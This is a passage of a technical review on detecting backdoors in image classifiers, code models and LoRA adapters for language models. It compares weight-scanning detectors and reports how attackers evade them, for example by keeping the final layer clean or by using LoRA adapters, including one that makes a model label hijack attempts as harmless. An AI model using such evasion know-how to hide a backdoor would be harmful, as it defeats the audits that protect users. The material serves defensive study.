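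The expected accuracy is hard to know because clean networks also differ in accuracy. The clean ResNet-56 in Hoffer and colleagues' experiments scored 93.03 percent on CIFAR-10, while the backdoored ResNet-18s that Min and colleagues tried to repair averaged 94.7 percent. If a penalty had lowered that average by another 1.44 points, it would still have been slightly higher than the clean ResNet-56's score.

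*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) states that a validation set, meaning labelled pictures kept out of training, is enough to recognise a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy. But to show that their own backdoors did not lower it, the researchers trained a clean ResNet-18 on the same task for comparison. It scored 68.49 percent on ImageNet, and the backdoored networks did equally well. Without the clean network, an auditor could not have told whether 68 percent was normal.

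The argument from accuracy is therefore strongest for a popular architecture with a published training recipe and a public test set. In the 2021 experiment, an auditor with all three could have spotted a typical penalised network, because its accuracy was six standard deviations below the average for unpenalised networks. For a one-off network from a vendor who doesn't disclose the recipe, a loss of one or two points would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because ordinary differences in training can cause the same loss and backdoors are presumably much rarer than mediocre training.

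### An experiment that would settle the cost

Researchers could resolve the conflict by training four versions of each network: a clean one, one with an ordinary backdoor, one with a penalised final layer and one with a fixed final layer. All four would need the same architecture, data and amount of training, and the backdoored versions would need the same trigger and target. For each attack, the researchers would then report every version's actual clean accuracy and attack success, instead of average changes from an unstated baseline.

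If clean accuracy varied as little as in the 2021 experiment, ten networks of each version would be enough to show a one-point difference clearly. Attack success may vary more, especially for attacks that sometimes fail, so comparing it could require more networks.

The experiment should also include poisoning rates below 10 percent, the standard rate in both 2026 papers. Min and colleagues' retraining results suggest that an attacker who poisons less data gives up less by leaving the final layer clean, but neither paper tested this.

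A single measurement of detection and attack success isn't enough to assess the penalty, because the attacker can choose its strength. *SpecGuard* (2026) shows a better way to report such a test, although it concerns language models. A small draft model proposes words, the main model accepts or rejects them, and SpecGuard treats a drop in the acceptance rate as a sign of a trigger. The paper reports detection and attack success together as the penalty gets stronger. At one strength, the backdoor was still fully effective and detection remained good, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. Suppressing the signal strongly also made the attack much less successful. The result held when the attacker directly targeted the acceptance rate.

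A similar curve for DFBScanner or HTell would show how much attack success remains when detection falls to the false-positive rate. The researchers could also test the argument from accuracy by giving auditors a limited set of test pictures and a mix of clean and evasive networks trained with different recipes. The auditors' error rates would show how often lost accuracy exposes a backdoor that the scanner has missed.

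## Where the mark weakens: other architectures, backdoor types and language models

A backdoor can escape a final-layer scan even when the attacker knows nothing about the scanner. In some networks the mark is faint, and in others it takes a form the scanner doesn't measure. A backdoor in a model that writes text may have no target class for the scan to find.

### Networks with several fully connected layers

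On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner's detection rate depends heavily on the architecture. Yu and colleagues trained 100 backdoored networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of attack and target class, and 430 of each on traffic signs. The table shows the share that DFBScanner detected.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Traffic signs, 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% |
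| GoogLeNet | 100% | 97.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 99% | 99.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 96% | 98.6% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 96.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 66% | 98.6% |

VGG-16 and the small network account for 54 of the 59 misses on CIFAR-10. Both end in several fully connected layers (layers in which every output depends on every input), while the other designs have only one. Yu and colleagues attribute the misses to this structure, because training spreads the backdoor's changes over all the fully connected layers and DFBScanner reads only the last.

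In the original three-class network, T's weight for the trigger feature had to exceed 4.5 for the backdoor to work. Suppose an extra layer multiplies the trigger feature by v, and the final layer gives the result a weight of u for T. Now u × v must exceed 4.5. Training tends to raise the two weights together, because each one's update is proportional to the other, so both might end up just above 2.1. The attack would be as strong as before, but the change in the final layer would be less than half as large.

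HTell tests the whole last block, so dilution should affect it less. It missed only 18 of 700 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. About 100 of the 700 had the small design, so even if all 18 misses were among them, HTell would have found about 82 percent of the backdoors in that design.

Yu and colleagues add that having only ten classes makes dilution worse. They argue that a final layer with few classes has little capacity, so the network must adjust its features more broadly to learn a backdoor, while with 200 classes, small local changes to the final layer are enough. The small network's results fit this account, since DFBScanner missed 34 of 100 backdoors on CIFAR-10 but only about 6 of 430 on traffic signs. On the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, its detection rate was 98.2 percent for VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16.

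But these datasets differ in more than the number of classes. Traffic signs follow a standard design, which Yu and colleagues suggest makes a backdoor easier to plant. DFBScanner also found all 20 backdoors in two small digit classifiers with ten classes and more than one fully connected layer, although all 20 used a simple patch. Training one architecture once on ten kinds of traffic sign and once on all 43 would test the effect of class count more directly.

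### A faint mark or the wrong statistic

The average-weight test's results vary even more between architectures. On GoogLeNet, it detected every backdoor in the small benchmark, for all ten attacks on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The next table compares it with DFBScanner on networks with eight kinds of patch trigger.

| Architecture | Average-weight test, CIFAR-10 | DFBScanner, CIFAR-10 | Average-weight test, traffic signs | DFBScanner, traffic signs |
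|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| ResNet-18 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 19 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Small convolutional network | 1 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 34 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 0 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 0 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

In PreActResNet-18, the average-weight test found none of the 72 backdoors, while DFBScanner found 68. The final layer therefore contains a mark, but the average weight doesn't reveal it, probably because the features can be negative as well as positive. The same seems to be true of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the average-weight test failed and DFBScanner found 96.8 percent of the backdoors.

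The small network on CIFAR-10 is a different case, because DFBScanner also missed three quarters of the patch backdoors there. If dozens of statistics computed from the same weights don't reveal the backdoor, the mark is probably faint. DFBScanner found simple patches in this network less often than the ten attacks of the main benchmark, of which it found 66 percent. Evidently, a trigger that is easy to see in the picture may still leave only a faint mark in the weights.

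### Backdoors without a single outlying class

All-to-all backdoors make every class a target, so no class necessarily stands out. Clean-label backdoors have a single target but shift that class's weights only slightly.

In the three-class network with its clean weights, a T picture containing the trigger already gets a probability of 99.98 percent for T, so cross-entropy training on it hardly changes the weights. An A picture with the same trigger and the false label T gets a probability near zero for T, and the resulting training step is about 4,000 times as large. Early in training the difference is much smaller, because the network can't yet recognise T pictures either. Some clean-label attacks also change the pictures' features. The label-consistent attack perturbs pictures to bring their features closer to the target class's average, and a clean final layer already assigns that kind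 of shift to the target.

For both types of backdoor, Yu and colleagues compare HTell's average probabilities with a clean profile, using cosine similarity as DFBScanner does.

Suppose clean three-class networks average (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and a suspect averages (0.45, 0.25, 0.3). No class exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the ordinary HTell rule passes the suspect. But the similarity between the lists is only 0.94, and a profile threshold of 0.95 would flag it. (The paper prints the rule with the inequality reversed, which makes sense only if its "cosine" is a distance.)

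The researchers also gave the average-weight test a clean profile, and compared both methods with BARBIE. The all-to-all tests covered seven architectures and ten attacks, and the clean-label tests covered four attacks on ResNet-18. The counts below are totals for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

| Detector | All-to-all found | Clean flagged | Clean-label found | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
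| Average-weight test with profile | 550 of 700 | 66 of 210 | 59 of 88 | 8 of 30 |
| BARBIE | 592 of 700 | 120 of 210 | 85 of 88 | 9 of 30 |
| HTell with profile | 693 of 700 | 8 of 210 | 86 of 88 | 3 of 30 |

The average-weight test improves with a profile but still raises far too many false alarms. It found only 2 of 50 all-to-all backdoors in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where HTell found all 50. The test's low detection rate again fits the idea that VGG-16's last layer holds little of the mark.

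HTell's clean-label result is less certain than its all-to-all result. HTell wrongly flagged three of 30 clean networks, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 27 percent. The test also covered only one architecture, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on others.

DFBScanner already uses a clean profile, so it needed no change. In a separate test, it flagged all 120 all-to-all backdoors, including all ten in the small network on CIFAR-10. This rate is higher than the 66 percent for all-to-one backdoors because an all-to-all attack disturbs every class's weights, which leaves more for the scanner to detect, and because the scanner didn't have to name a target. An auditor who relies on a profile alone learns only that the network looks abnormal.

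### Triggers designed to blend in

Adaptive-patch and LOTUS are designed to keep triggered pictures from forming a separate cluster in feature space.

In practice, Adaptive-patch was easy to detect. DFBScanner and HTell each found all 44 backdoors. The average-weight test found 43, including all 22 in VGG-16, although it had found only one of 32 ordinary patch backdoors in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and 18 of 40 on traffic signs. Yu and colleagues don't explain why the trigger designed for stealth was easier to detect in VGG-16, or report how closely the triggered features matched clean ones. The result shows that an attack designed to defeat one kind of detector may not evade another.

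The average-weight test missed most LOTUS backdoors, while HTell found nearly all of them, with two false alarms among 44 clean networks. Using several triggers can't fully explain the misses. If two triggers each activated their own unused feature in the three-class example, T would need extra weight on both, and its mean would rise twice as much. The triggers must interact with each other or with the picture's ordinary features so that the mean doesn't rise. The team did not test DFBScanner on LOTUS.

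### Models that classify program code

Hussain and colleagues found no sign of the 2021 signature in nine code models: CodeBERT, PLBART, three sizes of CodeT5 and four versions of CodeT5+. The backdoors made these models label vulnerable C and C++ programs as safe, or label different pieces of Java code as copies of each other.

The attackers' triggers were small edits to the code, either an added line that never affects the program, such as a check that always succeeds, or a renamed variable. With 2 to 5 percent of the training data poisoned, attack success was at least 97 percent for copies and at least 93 percent for renamed variables, but ranged from 43 to 87 percent for inserted lines in the vulnerability task.

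Hussain and colleagues also froze the pretrained weights of four models and trained only the classifier. This should have favoured the signature, because any backdoor had to be in the classifier's weights. Renamed variables triggered the backdoor 61 to 74 percent of the time, yet the target's weights still showed no shift. Inserted lines triggered it at most 25 percent of the time, so those models are weak evidence. Even the models with renamed variables were only about 55 percent accurate on ordinary programs, so their classifiers had learned little of the task.

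The researchers suggest two reasons for the missing signature. Code models are larger than the image networks of 2021, which could spread the backdoor over more weights. Code triggers are also subtler than photo filters, so the model may need only small changes to learn them. Size is unlikely to be the full explanation. In the HTell paper, the average-weight test found 37 of 48 backdoors in ResNet-18, 42 in ResNet-34 and 36 in the much larger ResNet-50. DFBScanner also found nearly all the backdoors in ViT-B/16, which has more parameters than the smallest CodeT5.

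The shift may also be missing because transformers such as CodeBERT normally produce both positive and negative features, whereas the 2021 argument requires features that are never negative. Its absence therefore rules out the 2021 signature in these models, but a backdoor could still leave a different mark in the final layer.

DFBScanner's statistics would also work poorly on these tasks, because with only two classes there is no group of normal classes to compare a suspect class against. Any two different numbers have z-scores of 1 and −1, and each lies half the range from their average. The scanner could therefore determine which class was higher on each statistic, but not whether the gap was unusual.

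According to the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), the same group looked beyond the classifier in a follow-up and found no significant differences between the attention weights and biases of clean and poisoned versions of CodeBERT on the vulnerability task.

### Why generated text has no target class

A code classifier still chooses between fixed labels, but a language model that writes text produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its final layer has one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and computes new logits at each step.

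An attacker may want a language model to insult the user or write insecure code whenever the trigger appears. The first token then depends on the prompt, and each later token depends on the ones before it. The backdoor has to change the probabilities of many tokens that are also common in ordinary text, so no single weight vector has to stand out. A backdoor that always produces the same word is closer to an image backdoor, because that word's token acts as the target class.

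Moving HTell to other tasks raises a similar difficulty. Yu and colleagues found visible differences between plots of clean and backdoored models, both for object detection and for choosing a sequence of actions. But they had to choose different outputs to measure for each task, and they gave no detection rates. They did not test HTell on text generation.

Final-layer scans face a more basic problem with language models, which people often adapt by downloading an adapter and attaching it to a public base model. The most common kind, LoRA, adds a matrix ΔW = BA to selected weight matrices, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than the original. The selected matrices are usually in the model's attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, and its MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The final layer then stays the same as in the base model,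 so scanning it gives the same result for every such adapter, clean or backdoored.

An attacker who uses LoRA therefore keeps the final layer clean without extra effort. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that make a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. In one run, poisoning 4 percent of the examples gave an attack success rate of 100 percent and a clean accuracy of 95.7 percent, the same as for the clean adapter. The experiment had no version with a trainable final layer, but training that layer could hardly have improved the attack.

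Lelle also located the backdoor by replacing the activations of individual components during a run. Doing this for the output matrices of MLP blocks in the middle and later layers cut the response to the trigger from 73 to 3 percent. Replacing the attention values made little difference. The MLP matrices whose weights had grown most did not have the largest effect, so even inside an adapter, the biggest weight change is not necessarily in the part the backdoor depends on most.

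### Scanning adapters instead of the final layer

Since the final layer holds no evidence, researchers look for the mark in the adapter's own update. Many use the update's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction. If the singular values are 6, 1 and 1, the strongest direction accounts for 75 percent of their total, while if they are 3, 3 and 2, it accounts for 37.5 percent. Researchers who use this method assume that a backdoor, as a narrow rule linking a trigger to a response, concentrates the update in fewer directions than ordinary training does.

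Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five such statistics for each of four attention matrices in one late layer. Their paper, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, is a revised version of the one that reported perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters. They trained a separate detector for each of three model families and tested each detector on 100 adapters. Later layers separated the two kinds of adapter much better than early ones, with layer 21 scoring 0.79 on a combined measure of separation and layer 9 scoring 0.07.

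Some of their backdoors made the model output the word "HACKED", and this word could sometimes be read from the update. The team took the strongest direction of one attention matrix in a Llama model and listed the 20 tokens that scored highest along it. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, a token from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average. At 1 percent, it was almost always missing from the list, as it was for clean adapters. So a fixed output can leave something like a target-class mark before the final layer, but the mark is unreadable when the poisoning rate is low.

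The perfect scores came from test adapters with the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested detection on kinds of attack that were absent from training. An attention block is made up of parallel units called attention heads. For each head in every layer, their detector computes 16 statistics of the singular values, and a logistic regression combines them all into a score. They compared it with the earlier singular-value detector and with PEFTGuard, a neural network that takes the raw updates as input.

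For each test, they trained on three attacks against Llama-2-7B adapters for classifying news and tested on a fourth. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (guessing would give 0.5).

| Trigger of the unseen attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Earlier singular-value detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare words | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
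| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The earlier detector's performance fell from perfect separation on its own benchmark to roughly chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that detector, because Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version with five pooled statistics, while the revised version keeps 20. Their collection of adapters also contains only two of the four attention matrices that the revised version uses. PEFTGuard was also at a disadvantage because the team stopped its training after 24 hours, before it completed three passes through the data.

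Z-PEFT did better on attacks and adapter types from its training set, with an area of 0.999, and also worked well on most unfamiliar adapter sizes. But the area dropped to 0.64 on one unseen attack from a different collection. It dropped to 0.26 on AdaLoRA, a variant that divides its capacity unevenly between matrices, when the training set included no AdaLoRA examples. An area of 0.26 is worse than guessing, since Z-PEFT rated the clean adapter as more suspicious than the backdoored one in about three quarters of pairs. With AdaLoRA examples in its training set, Z-PEFT separated the two perfectly. The mark was therefore present in AdaLoRA adapters, but Z-PEFT interpreted it in the wrong direction when trained without them.

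Lelle found that a simpler statistic, the variation in update size between an adapter's matrices, also worked better on some base models than others. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it perfectly separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones in a set of 34. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the area under the curve fell to 0.65, because the random starting values affected the updates more than the amount of poison did. On a small Llama model it was 0.56. The average update size did separate the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six and several statistics to choose from, so this could be luck.

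These detectors need known clean and backdoored adapters for calibration, much as DFBScanner needs its configuration set. Z-PEFT's benchmark supplies only the query and value matrices, two parts of the attention block, so it can't show whether the method would catch a backdoor like Lelle's, which depended mainly on the MLP blocks.

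## Whether inspecting earlier layers closes the gap

An attacker who keeps the final layer clean still has to put the backdoor somewhere, so an auditor can look for it in earlier layers. Some detectors send artificial features through the last several layers and study the output. Others compare weights from the whole network.

### Moving HTell's probes back one block

HTell normally feeds its random probes straight into the head. Yu and colleagues instead fed them into the last block of the feature extractor, whose output then went to the head. They tried this on the networks they had trained to evade HTell, 140 for each combination of dataset and kind of evasion. The table shows the share of these networks they detected.

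| Evasion and dataset | Probes at the head | Probes one block earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed final layer, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 92.1% |
| Fixed final layer, traffic signs | 5.0% | 89.3% |
| Penalised final layer, CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 78.6% |
| Penalised final layer, traffic signs | 38.6% | 69.3% |

A small change to the three-class network shows why inspecting earlier layers can work. Suppose its last block has four inputs, one for each class and one for the trigger. A clean block passes on the three class inputs as features and ignores the trigger input. A backdoored block does the same but also adds twice the trigger input to T's feature. If a trigger raises its input by 2, it adds 4 to T's feature, which is enough for a clean final layer to label an A picture as T. Uniform probes at the block's inputs give T the highest logit 87.5 percent of the time, while probes at the final layer still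 do so only a third of the time, as in a clean network.

Probing earlier layers helped less with penalised networks. On traffic signs, it missed 43 of them, compared with 15 of the networks with a fixed final layer. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A penalty may divide the backdoor between the final layer and the extractor, leaving it faint in both. An auditor could probe at both depths, but the paper doesn't report how many networks the two tests together would catch.

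The paper also gives no false-positive rate for the probes of earlier layers. The team kept the settings chosen for the head and expects new ones to improve detection, but unsuitable settings could also cause clean networks to be flagged. If a detection counted only when it named the right target, indiscriminate alarms can't explain the 92 percent, because they would name the right target for only about one CIFAR-10 network in ten.

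Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects defenders to inspect earlier layers. Such an attacker could keep the last block clean as well and have an earlier block feed the trigger into T's input. Probes at the last block would again favour T only a third of the time.

In the DFBScanner paper, Yu and colleagues also suggest inspecting earlier layers with their static scan, but they haven't tried it. The scan would have to change, because it compares the classes' weight vectors and an earlier layer has no separate vector for each class. Probes avoid this problem because they produce class probabilities from any layer.

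### Optimised features in the later layers

FreeEagle and BARBIE predate HTell and also examine the later part of the network. They compute suitable features by optimisation instead of drawing them at random.

*FreeEagle* starts from the idea that a backdoored network has to give the trigger priority over ordinary features. To do this, its later layers weaken the evidence for the source classes and favour the target. Strong features of a source class should therefore leave the target with a slightly raised probability, perhaps 1 percent where another class gets 0.001 percent. The detector looks for this in four steps:

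1. The auditor chooses a layer at which to cut the network. The paper recommends roughly the middle for networks of up to 30 layers and about the tenth layer for deeper ones.
2. For each class, FreeEagle searches for features at the cut that the later layers confidently assign to that class. The search minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large features, and FreeEagle averages the results of two searches.
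3. It sends each class's features through the later layers and records the probabilities of all the other classes.
4. For each class c, it averages the probabilities that c received from the other classes' features. This average is v_c.

It then measures how far the highest average stands out, using the quartiles Q1 and Q3 of all the averages:

M = (v_max − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

A high M means that one class attracts the features of many others, but a low M can also be suspicious. Cats and dogs look alike, so "cat" may have a high average even in a clean network. If a backdoor raises another class to a similar level, neither stands out and M falls. FreeEagle therefore measures how far M is from a typical clean value, which is 1.0 for colour pictures. In three VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, M was 0.96 for the clean one (a distance of 0.04) and 3.68 and 0.40 for the two with backdoors (distances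 of 2.68 and 0.60).

In its developers' tests on four datasets, FreeEagle found 97 to 99 percent of patch backdoors that worked on every class, with 3 to 4 percent false positives. It found 70 to 89 percent of backdoors that worked only on chosen source classes, a kind that the main benchmarks for DFBScanner and HTell don't include. It did worst on a natural trigger, a sheep standing in a green meadow, where it found 62 percent. These results used a separate threshold for each setting. With one threshold for all the networks, FreeEagle found 65 percent of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 4 percent of clean networks.

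Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *BARBIE* that attackers who make triggered and clean features hard to separate can easily defeat detectors that cluster features or measure the distances between them. BARBIE instead uses a "relative competition score", which measures how strongly features dominate the network's output. For each class, it searches for two sets of features, one that resembles normal behaviour and one that exaggerates any abnormal behaviour. It computes scores from both and compares them with limits set on clean networks.

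Both detectors did much worse than HTell when Yu and colleagues compared all three on the same networks in 2026. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Backdoored networks found | Clean networks flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle | 473 of 1,350 (35.04%) | 29 of 232 (12.5%) | 9 minutes |
| BARBIE | 1,186 of 1,350 (87.85%) | 137 of 232 (59.05%) | 102 minutes |
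| HTell | 1,336 of 1,350 (98.96%) | 4 of 232 (1.72%) | 12 ms |

BARBIE wrongly flagged 15 percent of clean networks trained on digits, but more than 60 percent of those trained on each of the other datasets. Yu and colleagues suspect that clean networks trained from different random starting values vary too much for its limits. BARBIE's detection rate also fell as networks grew, from 44 of 48 patch backdoors in ResNet-18 to 22 in ResNet-34 and 13 in ResNet-50. More optimisation steps might help with the larger networks, but BARBIE already took two and a half minutes for each ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

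FreeEagle's decline has several possible causes. For backdoors that worked on every class, its developers poisoned 20 percent of the training data, compared with 10 percent in the retest. They also used only one or two architectures for each dataset, and they warn that FreeEagle works less well on networks trained without random alterations to the pictures, such as shifts and flips. The retest doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

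HTell's developers ran this comparison themselves, using the official programs and retuned thresholds. The DFBScanner paper reports exactly the same percentages for BARBIE on a smaller benchmark, but some of them are possible only on the HTell benchmark, so they are not a second test. For example, 62.33 percent corresponds to 48 of the 77 clean CIFAR-10 networks in the HTell benchmark, but to no whole number of the 66 in the DFBScanner benchmark. FreeEagle's results differ between the papers, though its 38 percent detection rate in the DFBScanner comparison is nearly as low.

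### How far back to look

FreeEagle also tested how the auditor's starting layer interacts with where the attacker puts the backdoor. The attacker put it in the layers before a boundary and trained the rest of the network on clean pictures. The auditor always started from the same layer.

| Network | Auditor's starting layer | Attacker's boundary | Backdoored networks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, traffic signs | 10 | 10 | 44% |
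| GoogLeNet, traffic signs | 10 | 16 | 79% |
| GoogLeNet, traffic signs | 10 | 22 | 87% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 | 43% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 11 | 67% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 14 | 76% |

False positives stayed between 2 and 5 percent. An auditor who starts well before the attacker's boundary therefore recovers much of the detection and loses little on ordinary backdoors. In GoogLeNet, FreeEagle found 99 percent of ordinary backdoors when it started from layer 10 and 98 percent from layer 22. In VGG-16, it found 88 percent from layer 8 and 82 percent from layer 14.

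However, the auditor can't keep choosing earlier layers to inspect. *FreeEagle* relies on the layers before the inspected one to turn the trigger into a few distinct features, and layers close to the input may not have done so yet. Inspecting an earlier layer also gives the search more layers to work through.

The attacker has a similar difficulty, since the trigger almost stopped working when FreeEagle's developers confined the backdoor to GoogLeNet's first ten layers. This is the best evidence that evading deeper inspection weakens the attack, but it comes from one way of training the extractor, which taught it to copy the features of real target pictures. A better method might preserve more of the trigger's effect. The result also doesn't show how much the trigger would weaken if the attacker kept only the last block clean, which would be enough to counter HTell's earlier probes.

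An auditor who has pictures doesn't have to choose which layer to inspect. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows each picture through all the layers and ranks, at every layer, how close its features are to those of the class the network finally predicts. A stop sign with a trigger should start out close to other stop signs and approach the speed-limit signs only in later layers, whereas a real speed-limit sign should start out closer to them. The method gives more weight to the layers that separate the two kinds of picture most clearly. Its precision was above 90 percent against all the evasive attacks in the team's tests. But it judges individual pictures, so it is better suited to protecting a running system than to showing that a stored model file is clean.

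### Classifiers trained on the whole network's weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a simple classifier could separate clean from backdoored networks if it used the weights of every layer. They collected networks of known status and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each weight t_k a coefficient a_k and computes

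score = a_0 + Σ_k a_k t_k

The score converts to a probability that the network has a backdoor. A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many to fit a coefficient for each from a few hundred examples. In the standard version, the team therefore ranked the weight arrays (each layer has one or more) by how well each one alone separated the two groups, and kept the best 25. From those arrays, they selected the 1,000 individual weights that best separated the groups.

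To make the weights comparable, the team divided each array by its standard deviation, so that a network with generally larger weights wouldn't look unusual. This cancels a change that doubles a whole array, but not the feature-by-feature rescaling described earlier. When all the networks started from the same pretrained model, the team also subtracted that model's weights, which left only the changes made by later training.

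Another problem is that the order of neurons is arbitrary in networks trained from random starting values. Huster and colleagues tried several ways of aligning such networks, but none reliably did better than sorting the weights in each array from lowest to highest. For example, (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) both become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). Sorting discards each weight's position but preserves the full distribution. The table shows how sorting affects the area under the ROC curve.

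| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting was essential for networks trained from random starting weights, but harmful for most of the pretrained ones because their neurons already matched. The first three rows come from a 2022 competition whose organisers designed the backdoors to evade detection. The mark a backdoor leaves across the whole network was therefore still detectable despite some attempts to hide it, although none of those attempts were designed to evade this classifier.

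The method doesn't need the final layer. Huster and colleagues leave it out when networks have different lists of classes, because the final layers then have different dimensions. In those cases, anything the classifier detects must come from earlier layers. The relevant pattern can also be spread across the network. For one set of ResNets, the average size of the weight arrays was useless for separating clean from backdoored networks, but a classifier that used the size of each array separately was right 64 percent of the time.

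An auditor needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture for the method to work well, although 20 were enough for two simple networks that classified pictures of clothing. In a TrojAI round on language tasks, the team had only about 23 training networks for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the team added more networks, the average area rose to only 0.77.

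On the clothing networks, classifiers trained on one kind of trigger scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on another kind when the weights were sorted. But in TrojAI's round 13, where the test networks differed more from the training networks, the standard version scored 0.52, close to guessing. The best competing method scored 0.93. According to Huster and colleagues, the only successful technique in that round was a form of trigger search.

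An unfamiliar architecture is harder still. Each of the classifier's coefficients applies to a particular weight, so the classifier can't score a network whose weight arrays don't match those of the networks it was trained on. Someone would first have to train a new labelled collection of networks with that architecture.

These results fit TrojAI's finding that weight analysis works best on smaller networks. Reese and colleagues add that in large, complex networks the mark was no longer statistically significant, and that adapting a detector to a different kind of AI took considerable work. Huster and colleagues suspect that spare capacity helps hide a backdoor, and suggest choosing networks no larger than the task requires. In their hardest language task, they had less success with RoBERTa than with two less complex models. IARPA funded this research through TrojAI, so TrojAI's final report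 does not independently confirm it.

### What greater depth gains and costs

The detectors below can all scan a network without images, but setting them up requires other networks. The error rates for FreeEagle and BARBIE come from the 2026 retest, and those for DFBScanner and HTell come from their full benchmarks.

| Method | What it inspects | Networks needed for set-up | Time per scan | False alarms | What it can miss |
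|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | Final layer's weights | 1,024 in the original set | 1 ms | 4.2% | Backdoors with a clean final layer |
| HTell | Responses of the head | 570 | 13 ms | 2.1% | Backdoors with a clean head |
| FreeEagle | Responses of the later layers | Clean and backdoored examples | 9 minutes | 12.5% | Backdoors confined to earlier layers, and most ordinary ones in the retest |
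| BARBIE | Responses of the later layers | Clean examples for its limits | 102 minutes | 59% | Backdoors in larger ResNets |
| Linear classifier | Weights throughout the network | About 50 per architecture | Not reported | Not reported | Backdoors unlike those in the training set |

The methods differ in much more than depth, so the table doesn't show that looking deeper causes false alarms. HTell's probes at earlier layers come closest to testing depth alone, but their false-positive rate is missing.

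A backdoored network can have the same final layer as a clean one, but the two can't share the architecture and every weight, because they would then behave identically. Inspecting the whole network can therefore, in principle, find a difference that a scan of the final layer misses. But the auditor doesn't have the clean network for comparison, and has to recognise the difference among the ordinary variation between networks. Theoretical work in cryptography also shows that, under standard assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no efficient test will find.

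### A fast scan as the first filter

In the earlier example of a fast first filter, 100 of 10,000 networks had backdoors. Suppose half of those backdoors leave the final layer clean. At its measured rates, HTell would flag nearly all of the 50 ordinary backdoors, about four of the 50 with a clean final layer, and about 209 networks without backdoors. Running FreeEagle on these roughly 260 networks would take about 39 hours, compared with 62 days for the whole repository.

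But about 46 backdoored networks would never reach the slower detector. The auditor can use the fast scan to decide what to examine first, but shouldn't treat the networks that pass as cleared. Networks intended for critical uses need deeper inspection whatever their score. Once someone has measured the false-alarm rate of HTell's earlier probes, the auditor could run them on every network, since they add only one block to the calculation.

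The choice of slower detector also matters. If they performed as they did in the retest, FreeEagle would miss about two thirds of the real backdoors that the first scan had caught, and BARBIE would confirm more than half of the false alarms. If the auditor can get clean pictures, a trigger search suited to the task may be a better second step, given its record in TrojAI.

The value of a clean result depends on the attacker. When a network passes a scan, the odds that it contains a backdoor change by the factor

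(1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

For ordinary backdoors, HTell's overall rates imply that a pass multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 0.01. For traffic-sign networks with a fixed final layer, HTell found 5 percent of backdoors and flagged 1.7 percent of clean networks, so the factor is 0.97 and an auditor learns almost nothing from a pass. Moving the probes one block earlier would lower the factor to about 0.11 if the false-positive rate were 5 percent, but it would rise back towards 1 if the attacker also kept that block clean.

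Reese and colleagues therefore advise organisations not to rely on a single safeguard. They recommend checking where a model and its data came from, filtering inputs while the model runs and monitoring it for abnormal behaviour. None of these steps requires knowing which layers contain the backdoor.
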